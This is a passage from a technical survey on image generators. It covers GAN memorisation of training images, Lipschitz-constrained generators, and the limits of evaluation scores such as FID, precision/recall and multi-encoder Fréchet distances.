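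Feng and colleagues' measure has no held-out comparison, so it would also count new images as copies if they happened to be close to a training image. This matters for simple data such as MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, on which both GANs appeared to copy even when trained on the full dataset. The supplement attributes this to the simplicity of the digits, whose estimated intrinsic dimension is only about 13. One person's 1 can look almost exactly like another's, so some of these matches may be coincidences. Near-exact matches to one of 1,000 flower photographs are much less likely to be coincidences.

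Model size is a more likely reason. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are far larger than the GANs in Majhi and Bagchi's experiment and were among the best generators of their time. A weaker generator may be unable to render any image precisely enough to come within r₀ of it. The studies also differ in dataset, resolution and training procedure, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters. One could test the effect of size by varying it in a single GAN trained on fixed subsets and applying the near-duplicate count with a random held-out set. Feng and colleagues' results do show that the adversarial objective does not by itself prevent copying.

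Image quality also does not show whether a GAN has learned or merely copied its training images. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, human ratings of quality were high for the smallest subsets, where the models copied. Ratings fell as the subsets grew, then rose again with still more data. A developer who looked only at quality could prefer the copying model to one trained on several times as many images.

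Feng and colleagues suggest using the exponential trend to plan a dataset. A developer can train a GAN on one small subset and then predict the rate of copying for larger ones. These predictions had a median error of about 4.6 percentage points across the six combinations, but estimates of how many images are needed to avoid copying were sometimes off by many thousands.

### Staying accurate while keeping away from the sample

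A generator that replays its training sample can still learn the target at the optimal rate, so accuracy alone doesn't prevent copying. *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution* (2023) is about designing generators that combine high accuracy with a large distance from the training sample.

A constraint on the generator shows how they can be compatible. Let the noise z be uniform on a cube with d* dimensions and sides of length 1. Suppose that the generator never brings two noise vectors closer together by more than a factor L, so that

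‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≥ ‖z − z′‖ / L.

Such a generator has an L-Lipschitz left inverse, a function that recovers the noise vector z from G(z). The generator therefore cannot send a large region of noise vectors to almost the same output, as it would have to do to copy a training image often.

The left inverse gives a lower bound on the distance between the generated distribution and the training set. It maps the n training images to at most n points in the cube and increases distances by at most a factor of L. Since n points can't be close to every point in the cube, the Wasserstein distance between ν and μ̂ is at least c·n^(−1/d*)/L for some constant c. With d* = 20 and n = 50,000, adding up the volumes of balls around the points gives a lower bound of about 0.67/L.

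The constraint reduces accuracy only slightly if the target comes from a generator in the same class. In that case, if training finds the exact solution ν_n, Zhang and colleagues' bound reduces to W(μ, ν_n) ≤ 2W(μ, μ̂). If the generators are also Lipschitz and d* is at least 3, the right-hand side is of order n^(−1/d*), the same rate as for replay. Since W(μ̂, ν_n) is at most W(μ̂, μ) + W(μ, ν_n), and both terms are of that order, the constrained generator is, up to constants, as far from the training sample as an equally accurate generator can be.

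The constraint also limits how often the generator copies individual training images. A sample can lie within a distance r of a training image only if its noise vector lies within Lr of one of n points in the cube. This has probability at most n times the volume of a ball of radius Lr. For d* = 20, n = 50,000, L = 1 and r = 0.35, this bound is about one in a million.

But the bound depends strongly on L. For L = 2 it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times larger and no longer excludes anything. To use it, a developer would have to enforce a tight limit on how much the generator compresses its noise. An ordinary generator with ReLU layers has no such limit. The accuracy guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact solution and that a generator in the class can produce the target.

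## How close current adversarially trained generators come

Developers have to judge a generator of photographs from its samples, usually by comparing chosen statistics of generated and real images. Each evaluation score, like a discriminator, applies only a certain class of tests, so a good score shows only that the generated and real distributions are close on those tests.

### Means and covariances of features

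*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* introduced FID, now the most widely used score, in 2017. It passes each image through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers in the layer before the classification. Let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of these features over real images, and m′ and Σ′ the same over generated images. Then

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½),

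where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the squared W₂ distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

The features needn't be Gaussian, so different distributions can have an FID of zero. Suppose that an encoder returned only two numbers per image and placed ten equally likely modes at the corners of a regular decagon of radius 1. A generator that produces only every other mode covers the corners of a regular pentagon. Both distributions have their mean at the centre and a variance of ½ in every direction, so the FID is zero although the generator misses half of the modes. The averages of third and fourth powers also agree.

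*What FID Hides* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure with actual pixels. It starts with 512 small images of noise and adjusts them until their Inception means and covariances approach those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images are unrecognisable, but their FID is 24.7, lower than the 58.6 of a second set of real photographs. Both values are high because 512 images are far too few to estimate a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix. *MIND* (2026) notes that evaluations usually use 10,000 or 50,000.

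FID can also get worse as individual images get better. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate feature directions. When they gave the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps, its images scored better on a learned measure of quality, but their FID to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, was higher (worse). Two thirds of the increase came from one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject, because the extra steps had moved the model further towards simple compositions.

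### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed scoring a generator with two numbers, because a single number can't distinguish poor images from missing ones. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision as the probability that a generated image falls within the support of the real distribution, and recall as the probability that a real image falls within the support of the generated distribution. By these definitions, the pentagon generator has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½.

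Neither support is known, so the method estimates both by drawing a ball around each image's features, just large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours in the same set. An image counts as covered if it lies in any ball from the other set. The two scores therefore do not measure how often a generator produces images in each region. If it produced one of the ten modes 90% of the time and the others rarely, both scores could still be close to 1.

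### Training a fresh critic

As an alternative to fixed features, Gulrajani and colleagues used the held-out critic mentioned earlier, a new discriminator trained to separate generated images from held-out real ones. The score is the critic's final training objective, and lower is better. Their critic had three convolutional layers and used the Wasserstein objective with a gradient penalty.

To measure how much each score depends on diversity, researchers trained a GAN on ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels and asked how many stored training images were needed to score better than the GAN.

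| Score | Stored images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|
| Inception Score | 32 |
| FID | 1,024 |
| Critic with a quarter of the channels | 32,768 |
| Full critic | More than 1 million |

The difference between the two critics fits Arora and colleagues' theory, in which a generator that draws from a fixed list of images needs a longer list to fool a larger discriminator. The critic can also reveal overfitting. For a GAN with 18 million parameters trained on 50,000 images, the score against training images fell well below the score against held-out images.

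The critic processes 25.6 million generated images, 512 times as many as a standard FID calculation. For a diffusion model that needs 250 network evaluations per image, that is 6.4 billion evaluations. The results are repeatable, with a standard deviation of about 0.5% of the mean over 50 runs on the same GAN. But they depend on the critic's architecture and training, so laboratories would have to use identical code to compare results.

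Held-out images are also scarce, and a critic large enough to detect that a generator produces only a short list of images can overfit to the test set too. Gulrajani and colleagues compared scores from 10,000 and 1.29 million test images and found that this bias hardly affected the ranking of 64 GANs. A more serious problem is that the critic may give better scores to models trained against a similar critic. On CIFAR-10, their GAN scored 12.97, better than an autoregressive model (16.17) and a variational autoencoder (18.11), and they suggest that the similarity between the GAN's training objective and the evaluation objective may explain this lead.

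### One-step generators trained with a discriminator

Most recent results use frozen encoders. Lin and colleagues first reported their adversarial flow models in November 2025. The models generate images of a requested ImageNet class at 256 by 256 pixels, using the compressed space of a pretrained autoencoder. The generator and discriminator are standard transformers of the same size.

Training diverged with the adversarial loss alone. Lin and colleagues say this happened because the loss doesn't determine which image belongs to which noise vector, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good assignments. They added a penalty on the average squared distance between z and G(z), which favours the assignment that moves the noise least, and reduced it during training.

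The largest standard model, with 673 million parameters, reached an FID of 2.38 in one step. Repeating its blocks to make the network 112 layers deep, without adding parameters, lowered the FID to 1.94. StyleGAN-XL, a 2022 GAN that works directly on pixels, had already reached 2.30, so the advance is more in making ordinary transformers trainable than in improving the score.

Part of the score comes from guidance, an extra loss that rewards images an ImageNet classifier recognises. Guidance may improve FID partly because Inception, the network used to compute FID, is also an ImageNet classifier. Without guidance or augmentation of the discriminator's inputs, the FID was 3.98, which is still better than the 8.30 of SiT-XL/2, a flow model that works in the same compressed space and takes 250 steps.

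Adversarial training alone can now also turn large text-to-image models into one-step generators. In October 2026, *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) did this for SDXL and SD3.5-M with a single GAN loss. On 10,000 COCO prompts, the SDXL-based generator had an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for SDXL itself, and the SD3.5-M-based generator had an FID of 13.73, against 18.01 for SD3.5-M. These values aren't comparable with those for ImageNet, because the reference images and sample sizes differ. Li and colleagues also selected the training checkpoint with the best FID. On PickScore, a model of human preferences, the SDXL-based generator matched its teacher and the SD3.5-M-based generator was slightly worse than its own.

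The discriminator used by Li and colleagues reads features from a frozen encoder through a random mixing of channels and positions. With one fixed mixing, image quality eventually deteriorated, although the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a margin of about 5. When they substituted a fresh random mixing without retraining, the margin fell to about 0. New linear classifiers fitted to the mixed features separated real from generated images more easily under a fresh mixing than under the one used in training, so the generator had mainly removed the differences visible under the training mixing. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, while adaptive augmentation, the usual remedy for overfitting, only brought it to 14.38.

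The best non-adversarial one-step generators have lower FIDs on ImageNet. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to remove a fixed amount of noise, then matches generated and real features using a transport distance. Its 405-million-parameter model reached an FID of 1.19 in October 2026. A month earlier, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) had reported 1.11, but its generator used several steps.

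For comparison, 50,000 real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. An exact generator should also score about 1.68, because it would produce fresh draws from the target, as the validation set approximately is. Lowering FID from 1.68 to 1.19 is therefore not evidence that a generator has moved closer to the target. The same model scores 7.10 on an average over five encoders that Park and colleagues didn't train on, scaled so that real validation images score 1.

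### Training on the score itself

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (April 2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues used FID directly as a training loss. This had been hard because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in a batch. They kept running averages of the generated features' means and second moments, with each batch of 1,024 images contributing 0.1%, and sent gradients only through the current batch. Training existing one-step generators this way, without a discriminator, reduced their FID to as low as 0.72.

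Whether such a gain carries over to other features depends on the encoder. Yang and colleagues divide each Fréchet distance by that of real validation images under the same encoder, so real images score 1. The table shows these ratios for one small generator before and after further training. The encoders SigLIP and CLIP were trained on images with captions, while DINOv2 and MAE were trained on images alone.

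| Encoders matched in training | FID | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP | CLIP | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Matching Inception features cut the ratio measured with Inception by three quarters, but the ratio measured with CLIP by only a tenth. Matching SigLIP features more than doubled the FID but improved the CLIP ratio far more than matching Inception features did, and Yang and colleagues found that the resulting images had better object structure. In their preference study, people still chose real photographs more often than images from the best generator.

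*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that improving a generator's results on the encoder used in training can worsen its results on others. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training on Inception features, one generator's Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Adding a single learned noise pattern to all of another generator's images lowered that generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56, despite visible artefacts.

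Their remedy, from August 2026, is to bring back the discriminator. They add a fourth encoder to the three frozen ones in the last row of the table and train it to maximise the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while training the generator to reduce it. Multiplying all features by c would multiply this distance by c² without revealing any new difference between the images, so they rescale the features to give real images a fixed covariance. Without this step, the FID of one small generator rose from 1.00 to 10.69.

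The improvement carried over to the three encoders held out of training, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. For a generator with 459 million parameters, their average ratio fell from 5.46 to 3.20, while FID hardly changed (0.77 to 0.73). For the strongest generator, the average ratio fell less, from 2.69 to 2.50. In a test on a smaller model, adding a conventional discriminator to the Fréchet loss made the held-out average slightly worse, so the benefit depends on how the adversary is incorporated into the objective.

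### A score over fourteen encoders

In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (July 2026), Feng, Li and colleagues trained a generator against ten encoders at once, without a discriminator. For each encoder, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, an IPM whose test functions are smooth combinations of Gaussian bumps in feature space. It can detect differences beyond means and covariances. They gave the most weight to the encoders on which the generator was furthest from real images.

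They evaluate generators with a different distance. For each of fourteen encoders, they project the features onto 1,024 random directions, compute a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance along each, and divide the result by the value for real validation images. They then average over the encoders, so real images score 1. The strongest earlier generator, one of Yang and colleagues' models, scores 2.05. The new generator, which starts from that model, scores 1.30.

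The improvement was smaller on the four encoders left out of training. Their average fell from 1.98 to 1.54, while the average for the ten training encoders fell from 2.08 to 1.20. The excess over real images therefore shrank by about four fifths on the training encoders, but by less than half on the others. One of the four, the image encoder of the text-to-image model FLUX, showed no improvement. The four also aren't entirely independent tests, because the starting model had already trained on a successor to one of them, SigLIP.

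A stronger encoder doesn't remove the need for several. When Feng, Li and colleagues matched only DINOv2 features, the DINOv2 ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.01, almost the value for real images. Pictures of lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but typewriters still had implausible keys. Learned preference scores also have limits, since PickScore rated the final generator's images above real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons.

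### What the scores show about coverage

Yang and colleagues also report precision and recall, which are 0.75 and 0.66 for real validation images. Their best generator by the six-encoder average started at 0.80 and 0.59, and training on three encoders changed these to 0.77 and 0.68. Measured by recall, the generator now covers as much of the real distribution as the validation images do, so it is unlikely to be missing large regions.

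But these generators receive the class as an input, and evaluators usually request all 1,000 classes equally often, so a model can omit a whole class only by ignoring the label. A sample of 50,000 images contains only 50 per class. A variant that makes up 1% of its class would be missing from about 60% of such sets of 50, even if the generator produced it at the right rate. These scores can therefore hardly show whether rare variants are missing.

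There is less evidence for generators trained purely with a discriminator. Lin and colleagues' main comparisons use only FID, and Li and colleagues also measure prompt matching and visual appeal, but not recall. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (November 2026), a follow-up to Park and colleagues' non-adversarial method, does report precision and recall, along with a score over six encoders.

None of these scores measures how many distinct outputs a generator can produce or penalises it for reproducing training examples, so support size and copying need separate tests. A held-out critic would partly address both problems. One-step generation greatly reduces the compute this requires, since 25.6 million samples need only 25.6 million generator evaluations.
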